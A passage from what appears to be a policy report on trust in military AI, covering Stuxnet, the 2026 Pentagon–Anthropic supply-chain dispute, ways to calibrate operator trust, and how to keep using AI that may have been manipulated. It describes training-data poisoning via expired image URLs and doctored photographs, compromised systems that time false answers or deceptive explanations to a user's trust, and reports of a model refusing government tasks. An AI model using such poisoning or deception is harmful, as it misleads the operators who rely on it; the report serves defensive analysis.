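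The second experiment, in July 2025, suggests a smaller loss of quality. Teams had to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. According to the US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did, but was about as accurate. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. That is far more than a commander could read, so losing most of them would matter less than losing the speed.

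The personnel in these experiments were also used to planning without AI, an advantage that a future team may lack. A targeting cell that had shrunk after adopting software like Maven would have neither the staff nor the practice to go back to working without it.

### Stuxnet

If returning to manual work is that expensive, an adversary might try to force it. Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the most famous attack on people's view of their own equipment. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have used it against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

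Ralph Langner, a German control-systems engineer, analysed Stuxnet's code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). Stuxnet attacked enrichment centrifuges, which are tall cylinders that spin at very high speed, in two ways. An early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the centrifuges while the recording looped in the control room. A later version sometimes spun the rotors well above their normal speed and sometimes slowed them almost to a stop. Langner argued that the attackers could have destroyed many centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out gradually, so that the engineers would think they could not master the technology.

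The best-known evidence about the engineers' confidence comes from David Sanger, who reported in the New York Times in 2012 that Iran had posted people inside the plant to watch the machines and radio back what they saw. When a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians would shut down whole groups of 164 to search for sabotage, and they dismissed staff. If this is accurate, the search took far more machines out of service than the failures did. Similarly, one false output can force an office to check all 200 in a batch.

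Sanger relied on unnamed American officials and on talk that had circulated through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The officials had reason to present their operation as clever, and no Iranian engineer has confirmed the story in comparable detail. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), used the agency's inspection data to argue that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while Stuxnet was supposedly damaging the plant.

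Stuxnet is therefore fairly good evidence that an attacker can make engineers doubt themselves and their machines, but weak evidence that such doubt changes the outcome of a large programme. The attack also depended on the engineers trusting the control room's readings. Once they sent people to look at the centrifuges directly, the replayed readings were no longer much use to the attackers.

### Distrust as a strategic aim

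Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, made the broader argument in *A World Without Trust* (Foreign Affairs, 2022). She contended that repeated smaller cyberattacks, which gradually destroy the trust that markets, governments and armed forces depend on, are a greater danger than the sudden, devastating attack people prepare for. Her account of how harm could build up is persuasive but difficult to test, because trust in institutions falls for many reasons and the share due to hackers is hard to isolate.

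Chinese military writing supports the idea only indirectly. Jeffrey Engstrom's *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), a RAND study of that literature, describes a theory in which one side wins by paralysing its opponent's network of sensors, communications and commanders. Making commanders doubt their information would be one way to do that, although the theory puts more weight on cutting off or corrupting the information itself. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) found that Chinese defence experts worried about whether their own side's AI was trustworthy and secure. They can presumably see the same weakness in an opponent's AI.

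The most direct treatment is RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which its European arm published in September for the British Foreign Office. It asks how attacks on military AI might affect strategic stability, roughly the degree to which rival states can get through a crisis without going to war. Using five scenarios, RAND found that such attacks could do harm in several ways:

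- Allies and adversaries may take British defence less seriously if they believe its AI is vulnerable, whether or not it is. An ally who doubts a British targeting system might, for instance, insist on confirming its output before acting on it, which would slow a joint operation.
- Governments may struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, or to work out who was responsible. If a warning system failed during a crisis because of a bad software update, its owners might blame the enemy and retaliate.
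- Some countries use the same communications for conventional and nuclear forces. An attack meant for the conventional side could hit the nuclear side by accident, and the victim might misread it as preparation for a nuclear strike.

The first finding is the most relevant here because it concerns perceived vulnerability. An adversary might weaken an alliance by persuading its members that a system is compromised, without breaking into it. But scenarios explore what could happen and don't show how likely it is. In a slightly calmer report on NATO, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that military AI does not create new kinds of vulnerability, though it leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

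### Why an attacker might prefer to stay hidden

There is a good case that causing distrust on purpose is a poor strategy. An attacker who wants users to lose trust has to let them see errors, and the victim can tell from those errors that something is wrong. Investigators then look for the intruder, engineers repair the system, and the attacker probably loses network access that took months or years to gain. An intelligence service that can read an enemy's target list will seldom give up that access to make the enemy's analysts trust their systems less.

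An attacker might do better to give up quiet access and cause visible errors if the access will soon end anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that quiet access is worth 1 unit a week to an attacker who expects to keep it for another 50 weeks, and that a burst of visible errors would do 10 units of damage before ending the access. The attacker should stay quiet, because 50 units is more than 10. If the attacker expects to lose access next week, perhaps because a war is about to start and the victim will disconnect its networks, the visible errors become the better choice. Attackers therefore seem most likely to cause distrust on purpose at the start of a war or in the middle of a battle, when a few hours of hesitation could matter a great deal.

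Distrust is also hard to cause on purpose. In the experiments described earlier, people's willingness to use a faulty tool fell less than its failures justified, and distrust of one tool spread to others in only some studies. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argues more generally that attackers in covert cyber operations usually lose control over the results when they try to act faster or cause greater effects. An operation that has to shake an enemy's confidence at a particular time needs speed, large effects and control together.

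These objections apply mainly to attacks from inside a network. A spoofer outside the aircraft has no access to lose and can keep transmitting after every pilot in the region knows about the spoofing. The same is true of someone who floods a sensor with decoys or merely spreads a rumour that a system is compromised. An adversary who wants distrust would do better to use these methods and save any hidden access for misleading people who still trust the system.

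The public record contains no clear case of a state attacking a military decision-support system mainly to make its users distrust it. Such an attack is plausible and planners should take it seriously, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that distrust is harmful.

### The Pentagon stops trusting a supplier

In 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, decided it could no longer trust Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, because of a dispute over terms of use rather than an attack. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* traces the dispute to talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, in which the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes.

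Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling.

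The Pentagon's case was partly about tampering. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

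### Could the supplier change a model in use?

A supplier might do this by tampering with the copy the military is already running, or by training the next version to behave differently and waiting for the military to install it.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that the government abandoned the first argument, that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The appeals court relied on the second, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. The court also gave weight to occasions when the model had reportedly refused tasks the government had set, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

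The court is right that a supplier can change how the next version of its model behaves, and the backdoor research described earlier suggests that a customer's tests might miss a well-hidden change. But every company that trains models for the military has this ability, and a contract allowing all lawful uses does not remove it. Anthropic stood out because it stated its restrictions openly, whereas a supplier planning sabotage would sign the contract.

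The Pentagon has a stronger argument about availability. A commander needs to know before a battle whether the software will do what she asks. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) stresses the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, and Anthropic accepted in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The company objected to the use of a law that it said Congress had designed to stop deliberate sabotage by hostile actors.

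Of Lee and See's three grounds for trust, the Pentagon mainly doubted the supplier's purpose, although its complaint about refusals concerned performance. More accurate output would therefore not have settled the dispute.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately and won one of the cases.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
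|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| On the risk of tampering | The Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works | Anthropic's role in training new versions was enough |
| On the Pentagon's motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |

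Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the California judge thought Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the technical misunderstanding if the government had given it the chance. The appeals court said it did not dispute her conclusions under the narrower law, but that the 2018 Act covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that a judge in the majority had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

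In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the Act's other terms, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deception and subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, the designation may have made the Pentagon's remaining suppliers more compliant without making their models safer from tampering.

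### What the break has cost so far

The Pentagon does not appear to have published what it spent on replacing Claude, and most available figures measure Anthropic's losses. The company's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A company seeking an emergency court order has an incentive to emphasise its losses, so the top of that range may be too high. Contractors that had built Claude into their own products must also replace it in their work for the Pentagon.

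The timetable gives a better idea of the cost to the military. In February, Hegseth called Anthropic a danger to national security but announced that it would continue to provide its services for up to six months to allow a smooth transition. American forces used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. The Pentagon may have found Claude too useful to give up at once, or it may not have considered the danger urgent. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the California court treated the continued cooperation as a major weakness in the government's case.

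The episode also suggests that a foreign adversary could damage trust with little effort by spreading a rumour that a supplier had secretly altered its model. The rumour would be hard to disprove quickly, and a government already in dispute with the supplier might be inclined to believe it. There is no sign that anyone tried this with Anthropic.

The appeals court's ruling, which is still in force, lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. It does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government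 opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the government since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and no decision on the request appears to be public yet. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities.

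## How can an operator's trust be matched to a system's reliability?

Staff need to follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Telling them to trust it more, or less, won't achieve this, because too much trust and too little can both be disastrous. Researchers have tested several ways to help, with mixed results, partly because they disagree about what counts as success.

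### Scoring people on right and wrong advice

How much people say they trust a system partly predicts whether they will follow its advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

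A trust rating does not show whether a doctor can tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. To find that out, researchers record her first answer, the advice and her final answer, and compare all three with the correct diagnosis. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves out cases in which her first answer matches the advice, since these don't show whether she relied on it, and sorts the rest into four outcomes.

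| | User switches to the advice | User keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, first answer wrong | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice wrong, first answer right | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Suppose two analysts each disagree with the software 100 times about whether a vehicle is a launcher or a truck. The software is right in 60 of these cases and the analyst in 40. (The numbers are invented.)

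| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels followed, out of 60 | 55 | 36 |
| Wrong labels followed, out of 40 | 5 | 24 |
| Overall reliance | 60% | 60% |
| Final answers correct, out of 100 | 90 | 52 |

Both analysts follow the software equally often, but B follows right and wrong labels at the same rate, so she is no better than chance at telling them apart. She would do better to accept every label, which would give her 60 correct answers.

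If B's supervisor tells her to be more sceptical, she may start following only 40% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones. She then follows 16 wrong labels instead of 24, but she also rejects 36 right ones instead of 24, so her correct answers fall from 52 to 48. Many attempts to reduce over-trust could have this result, and researchers who counted only how often people followed wrong advice would record a success. In their review, Raees and Papangelis count seven experiments in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it did harm and six with no clear effect.

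### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, calculate how much accuracy each kind of mistake costs. They define a person's reliance level as how often she follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare her score with three others:

- The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following her own judgement.
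- The benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational person who has the same information.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score that a rational person could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark. It is the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score. It is the score lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline.

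Suppose the evidence on the screen would let a rational analyst get all 100 disputed vehicles right. The benchmark is then 100, the baseline is 60 and the gap is 40. Analysts A and B both follow the software 60% of the time, which is the ideal rate, so neither has any reliance loss. A's discrimination loss is 10/40, or 25%. B's is 48/40, or 120%, because she does worse than the baseline. An analyst who accepted every label would have a reliance loss of 100% and no discrimination loss. (In practice the evidence would not settle every case, so the benchmark would be lower.)

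The two losses need different remedies. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this hardly hurt their performance. Almost all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so lowering everyone's trust would hardly have helped.

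The size of that discrimination loss is less certain, because the main estimate of the benchmark assumes a rational person could have known the experiment's results in advance. This makes the best possible score look too high. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

A targeting cell would find these measures hard to use. It may not learn for weeks whether a label was right, and it has no record of the analyst's first answer unless the software prompts for one before showing the label.

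### Confidence figures

A system's confidence figures are well calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the labels it gives 80% confidence are correct. Analysts can use such figures to decide which labels to check, which should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

People don't always act on accurate probabilities. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed online participants a model's forecasts of rain or of whether borrowers would repay a loan. A standard correction reduced the typical gap between the rain model's probabilities and how often it actually rained from about nine percentage points to less than one, but this alone did not bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts. People tend to read high probabilities as lower than they are. By the formula the researchers used, 90% feels like about 79%.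 When the researchers exaggerated the corrected probabilities to compensate, decisions followed the forecasts significantly more closely. Participants' stated trust did not differ between versions.

Armed forces should be wary of copying this, because auditors would struggle to check a display that exaggerates on purpose, and a false figure does more damage the more closely people follow it. The experiments also measured how closely decisions tracked the forecasts, not how good the decisions were. The wider evidence is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's certainty significantly improved reliance, but Nizri and colleagues cite a study in which confidence figures helped people calibrate their trust without improving the joint decisions.

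Military personnel respond to stated uncertainty. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, showed videos of two house searches to 64 civilians and 65 members of the Dutch armed forces. A different drone gave advice in each search, and only one stated how certain it was. Both groups trusted that drone more, although the difference was small (3.54 against 3.35 on a six-point scale among the military participants). But both drones gave one piece of badly wrong advice at the same stage of the search. The certainty figures therefore raised people's trust in a drone that performed no better, which is an improvement only if they had trusted it too little.

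An attacker can defeat a confidence display without changing its figures. Suppose a system labels 1,000 vehicles with 90% confidence each, and 900 of the labels are right. If the attacker makes five more labels wrong, 89.5% are right and the 90% figure still looks well calibrated, but it misleads the analyst about those five vehicles.

An attacker could also do harm by lowering the AI's confidence figures, without falsifying any labels. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who saw figures that were too low ignored the AI more often, and its help improved their accuracy less.

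### Explanations and source data

An explanation can help an analyst tell good advice from bad if the bad advice comes with visibly bad reasons. As described earlier, persuasive false explanations remove that clue. But explanations often help less than expected even when nobody is attacking the system.

*AI Knows Best* (2025) compared professional tutors with lay people on tutoring decisions. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the lay people 76%. When the AI explained its label only with written reasoning, the tutors no longer did significantly better than the lay people.

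Explanations may also raise trust most when people already agree with the system. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, a study funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave 263 civilians simulated medical triage decisions. Participants trusted the AI more when it made the same choice as they did, and explanations raised trust most in those cases. The overall effect of explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and triage choices often have no agreed right answer, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. If the pattern holds, an explanation would reassure an analyst most when she agrees with the software, even if both are wrong.

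Source data, such as the original image or intercepted message, lets the analyst judge the evidence for herself. Providing it closed the gap in trust between AI and human intelligence among Israeli personnel, though that doesn't show they made better decisions. Source data helps most against manipulation if it reaches the analyst by a separate route. She can catch a false label by opening an image from another sensor, but if the compromised software also chooses the extract she sees, it may choose one only because it supports the label.

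### Deciding first and forced pauses

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. They can require users to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, make them wait for the advice, or show it only on request. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time.

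| | No AI | AI with a simple explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced thinking undid a little less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions, but overall performance hardly changed, so people must have gained less from the right ones. Judging from the averages, success when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. On those figures, forced thinking prevents 19 mistakes per 100 wrong suggestions and causes five per 100 right ones, so it prevents as many mistakes as it causes when the AI is wrong about one time in five. With software that is right 95% of the time, it would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

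This calculation is rough, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test the five-point difference. Forced thinking may also be worth a few extra mistakes if following wrong advice is far worse than rejecting right advice, as it often is before a strike.

Later evidence is also mixed. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who decided before seeing the AI's prediction and those who saw it straight away. Guo and colleagues, who also reanalysed this experiment, think that conclusion needs another look because the best achievable scores differed between the two groups. The cadets and civilians in the aircraft surveys by Kahn and colleagues all decided first, so those surveys can't show whether deciding first helped.

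If the analyst searches an image before the software draws any boxes, she may find a launcher that the software missed. A pause after an alert wouldn't help her find it, because a missed launcher triggers no alert. But nobody can check 10,000 vehicles this way, and even a ten-second pause would use up a sixth of the minute she has.

### Support that adapts to the user

Forced thinking and explanations can push people too far in one direction, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried using them only when a person's trust was very high or very low. Their participants were the doctors described earlier and graduates answering school science questions. Each person worked through 30 problems, learned the right answer after each one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI, which was right 64% or 71% of the time.

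The AI added reasons to believe its answer when trust fell below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8.

| Change compared with no added support | Supporting reasons at low trust | Opposing reasons at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | Down 13–31% | – |
| Over-reliance | – | Down 10–23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

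The ranges cover three combinations of task and AI. Total inappropriate reliance is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, so the decrease in one was larger than any increase in the other. Always showing supporting reasons was less helpful and made the doctors less accurate. Showing both kinds of reasons, each at the right time, gave the best results.

These are some of the most encouraging results for any method, but the 38% and 20% figures are the best results from two different experiments. They also cover only cases in which the person disagreed with the AI and had very high or very low trust, so the improvement across a whole working day would be smaller. Each group had only 20 or 30 people. Participants also had to wait 15 seconds after seeing a supporting explanation, so some of the gain may have come from the wait. In a separate test, a ten-second pause when trust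 was high reduced inappropriate reliance without any explanation.

The method would be difficult to use in a targeting cell for three reasons. Analysts rarely find out straight away whether the software was right, a problem that also affects the automatic method in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025). They would also have to keep rating their trust, because the researchers' best estimates from behaviour had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's own ratings. Finally, an analyst whose software is right 95% of the time should have a trust rating above 8, so she would see opposing reasons beside almost every label, and they would probably lose much of their effect.

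Manipulation is a more serious problem. A compromised system could present its strongest arguments for a false label when the analyst became suspicious, or give false answers only when trust was high. The hostile trivia assistant described earlier timed its wrong answers similarly. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using a model of someone's trust to mislead them.

### Training with realistic failures

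Training could teach people when a particular system fails, which analyst B does not know. Trainees would work through recorded cases that instructors have seeded with wrong outputs, and learn after each case whether the software was right. Research cited by Nizri and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to work, since it found that a model's stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust more than its confidence figures did.

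The military experiments described earlier don't test this kind of training. Kahn and colleagues gave people practice rounds with feedback on whether they had identified the aircraft correctly, which taught them the task but not the adviser's weaknesses. The Australian trainees were only warned that labels might be wrong, and afterwards they seemed to ignore right and wrong labels alike.

Instructors would have to choose the error rate carefully. If real software is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, trainees could finish a realistic session without seeing an error. If instructors raise the rate to one in five, trainees will see many errors but may leave too suspicious of the software. They may also do better at catching errors in training than at work, since the document checkers described earlier missed a larger share of fakes when fakes were rare. A course could start with frequent errors and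 end with a long session at the normal rate.

Instructors should also include outputs that look wrong but are right. Without them, a trainee can get a perfect score by rejecting everything that looks wrong. Short tests also can't grade individuals very precisely. If a trainee catches 15 of 20 seeded errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%.

Planting errors in live work would keep people alert for longer, as airports try to do with simulated explosives. In a targeting system, somebody would have to ensure that no one fired at a planted target. The organisation would also need a secure list of the planted errors, or its investigators might mistake them for an attack.

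Even good training will prepare people better for malfunctions than for manipulation. Instructors can show how snow affects an algorithm because they have seen it happen, but an adversary will look for cases the course leaves out. A team playing the adversary could partly make up for this by choosing errors that fit what trainees expect to see.

### Repairing trust after an error

Trust repair is what a system or organisation does to restore trust after a mistake. It makes sense only if people now trust the system less than its reliability warrants.

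Kox and colleagues tested an apology in their house-search videos. Halfway through each search, the drone reported that the way was clear, and the participant then found a thief or a smoking bomb. For half the participants, the drone apologized and explained that a sensor had failed. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 6 before the error, just after it, and after the drone's next advice.

| Average trust | Before the error | Just after | At the end |
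|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Military personnel | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Civilians who received the apology regained 0.80 points of trust, compared with 0.34 for those who did not. Among the military participants, the apology made no significant difference. Some of them said that soldiers will admit "I was wrong" but rarely say sorry, so the wording may have been the problem. The study had only 65 participants, so it could also have missed a modest effect. Trust recovered somewhat even without an apology, though neither group returned to its starting level. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations found mixed results, and that none of them fully restored trust in a study of repeated errors.

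The reason given for an error also affects how trust recovers. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot led its human partner into danger. When the robot blamed a mistake, trust recovered. When it explained that it had weighed the options and deliberately put its partner at a disadvantage, people regained faith in its ability but believed even less that it cared about them. An organisation that discovers an attack may face a similar problem. Engineers can show that the software is accurate again, but users may still doubt that it serves their interests.

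These experiments measured what people said about the drone or robot. An apology can improve that without changing whether anyone follows the machine's advice, and it is no evidence that the fault has been fixed. A compromised system could apologise and blame a bad sensor, which is believable because it is usually true. *When Robots Say No* cites a study in which blaming outside causes repaired trust better than any other explanation, which would make this excuse useful to an attacker.

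Showing people that the fault is fixed should be safer. The French army did something like this with its parachute-packing machine. Engineers could retest targeting software on the cases it got wrong and on new ones, and let analysts check the results against independent evidence.

However, a visible correction may not increase trust much. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned university courses with a human adviser. When an AI caught the adviser's mistake, participants' trust in the AI did not rise. This result may not apply to software that has recovered from its own mistake.

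### Which methods reduce both problems?

A method that helps people tell right advice from wrong can reduce both over-trust and under-trust, whereas a method that only changes how willing they are to follow advice will reduce one problem and worsen the other.

| Method | Over-trust | Under-trust | Tests on soldiers or officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figures | Can fall | Can fall | Dutch military, trust ratings only |
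| Explanations | Often rises | Can fall when trust is low | Dutch police, no change in trust |
| Source data | Unclear | Unclear | Israeli military, no score for right and wrong advice |
| Deciding first or pausing | Falls | May rise | Cadets decided first, but with no comparison group |
| Trust-adaptive support | Falls | Falls | Doctors, but no soldiers or officials |
| Training with seeded errors | Depends on the cases | Depends on the cases | Cadets, but without this training |
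| Apology | May rise | Can fall | Dutch military, trust ratings only |

Trust-adaptive support has the best evidence of reducing both over-trust and under-trust, but it depends on quick feedback that few military units have. Well-calibrated confidence figures are more practical and probably worth showing, as long as someone keeps comparing them with results. Forced thinking mostly reduces over-trust but adds some under-trust, which is worthwhile when acting on a wrong output would be much worse than ignoring a right one.

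There is little evidence on which methods of calibrating trust work under time pressure. The aircraft surveys limited people's time but did not compare methods. Several of the better results came from slowing people down, which is hard for a cell expected to decide on 1,000 targets an hour.

Most of these experiments also used accidental errors. Explanations are the main exception, and they worked badly when researchers made them deceptive. Confidence figures, explanations and adaptive support all appear on the same screen as the advice, so an attacker who controls the screen can use them to mislead the user. Having analysts decide before they see the advice is harder to corrupt because they rely on their own reading of the image. This still fails if the attacker has also altered the image, and it takes too long for routine use, but a second analyst who has not seen the software's label could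 do it before a strike.

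## How can an organisation keep using AI that may have been manipulated?

An organisation that suspects someone has tampered with its software can stop relying on the affected outputs and keep using the rest, if it knows roughly which outputs have gone wrong. This is usually better than carrying on as before or switching everything off. Its chances of identifying those outputs in time depend mostly on what it did before the attack.

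In an invented case, an army intelligence cell of six people uses software that labels about 1,000 vehicles a day in satellite and drone images. On 1 June the supplier delivers a new version, trained on extra photographs from a commercial image library. An adversary has slipped doctored photographs into that library, so the new version labels missile launchers under one kind of netting as trucks, and nobody notices until 19 June.

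### Before the attack

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what people did to it. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain advise organisations on keeping such records. They recommend computing a cryptographic hash of each item of data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the item. They also recommend that whoever revises the data sign the change digitally, and that the log let people add entries but never edit old ones.

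Hashes stop some attacks outright. Some public image collections are lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses have expired. Anyone who buys an expired address can replace the pictures there, and developers who later download the collection get the replacements. The agencies estimate that an attacker can often buy enough addresses to poison a collection for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. If the people who compiled the list published a hash of each picture, developers can discard every picture that no longer matches its hash.

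But a matching hash shows only that the data has not changed since it was hashed. In the invented case, the adversary doctored the photographs before the library catalogued them, so every hash matches and the supplier uses the photographs in good faith. The record is still valuable because it shows that the library's photographs first went into the June version.

Not every agency keeps such records. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* summarises a review by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, of how the Department of Homeland Security managed an AI tool that detects personal information. The department had fully adopted only four of 11 recommended practices, and it had not documented where the tool's data came from or assessed whether the data was reliable.

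The software's outputs need labels too. Each label should record which version produced the output, from which image, and whether a person has checked it. The label also has to stay with the output when someone copies it into a report, which did not happen with the chatbot's claim about the Chinese cargo ship. The NSA and its partners recommend content credentials, signed details of a file's origin and edits, but caution that these can't show whether the content is true. The credentials are also lost if an analyst retypes a finding into a new document.

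Organisations can also pay people, usually called a red team, to attack their own systems, but armed forces have little experience of doing this with AI. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* describes SABER, a programme to build a model red team with the tools and skills to attack military AI. DARPA says researchers have mostly tested such attacks in well-controlled conditions, and that the risks to systems in the field "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told the agency that there is no well-developed way to assess those systems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported in February 2026 that the company had won a $3.9 million SABER contract. The research is sensible, but a unit that suspects its AI has been manipulated can't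 yet call on SABER for help.

A red team that finds nothing is only modestly reassuring. In the invented case, the testers try painted panels, decoys and stolen passwords, but not that kind of netting.

Limits on how people may use the software can protect against faults that no tester thought of. The cell's rules let the software decide which images analysts see first, but an analyst must look at the images herself before anyone declares a road free of launchers. This check takes a few hours a week and covers the mistake that would do the most harm. A good limit depends on how bad an unnoticed error would be and whether anything else would reveal it. Average accuracy is a poor basis for setting limits, since the June version is about as accurate as the May version.

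### While the system is running

On 19 June a drone crew films a launcher at a site where the software had reported a truck. The drone is a good check because the crew can see the vehicle themselves, without relying on the supplier, the image library or the model.

The cell already had another check, a second model from a different company, which had also reported a truck. But that company had bought photographs from the same library.

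Comparing two models catches fewer mistakes if they were trained on the same data, because they tend to make the same ones. Suppose each model mislabels 100 vehicles in 10,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model will repeat only about one of the first model's 100, and comparing the two will expose the other 99. If half of their mistakes have a common cause, the second model will repeat about 50. Both models learned about netted launchers from the same doctored photographs, so they always agree about those launchers. Adding the second model may even do harm, because an analyst who sees two models agree has less reason to check for herself.

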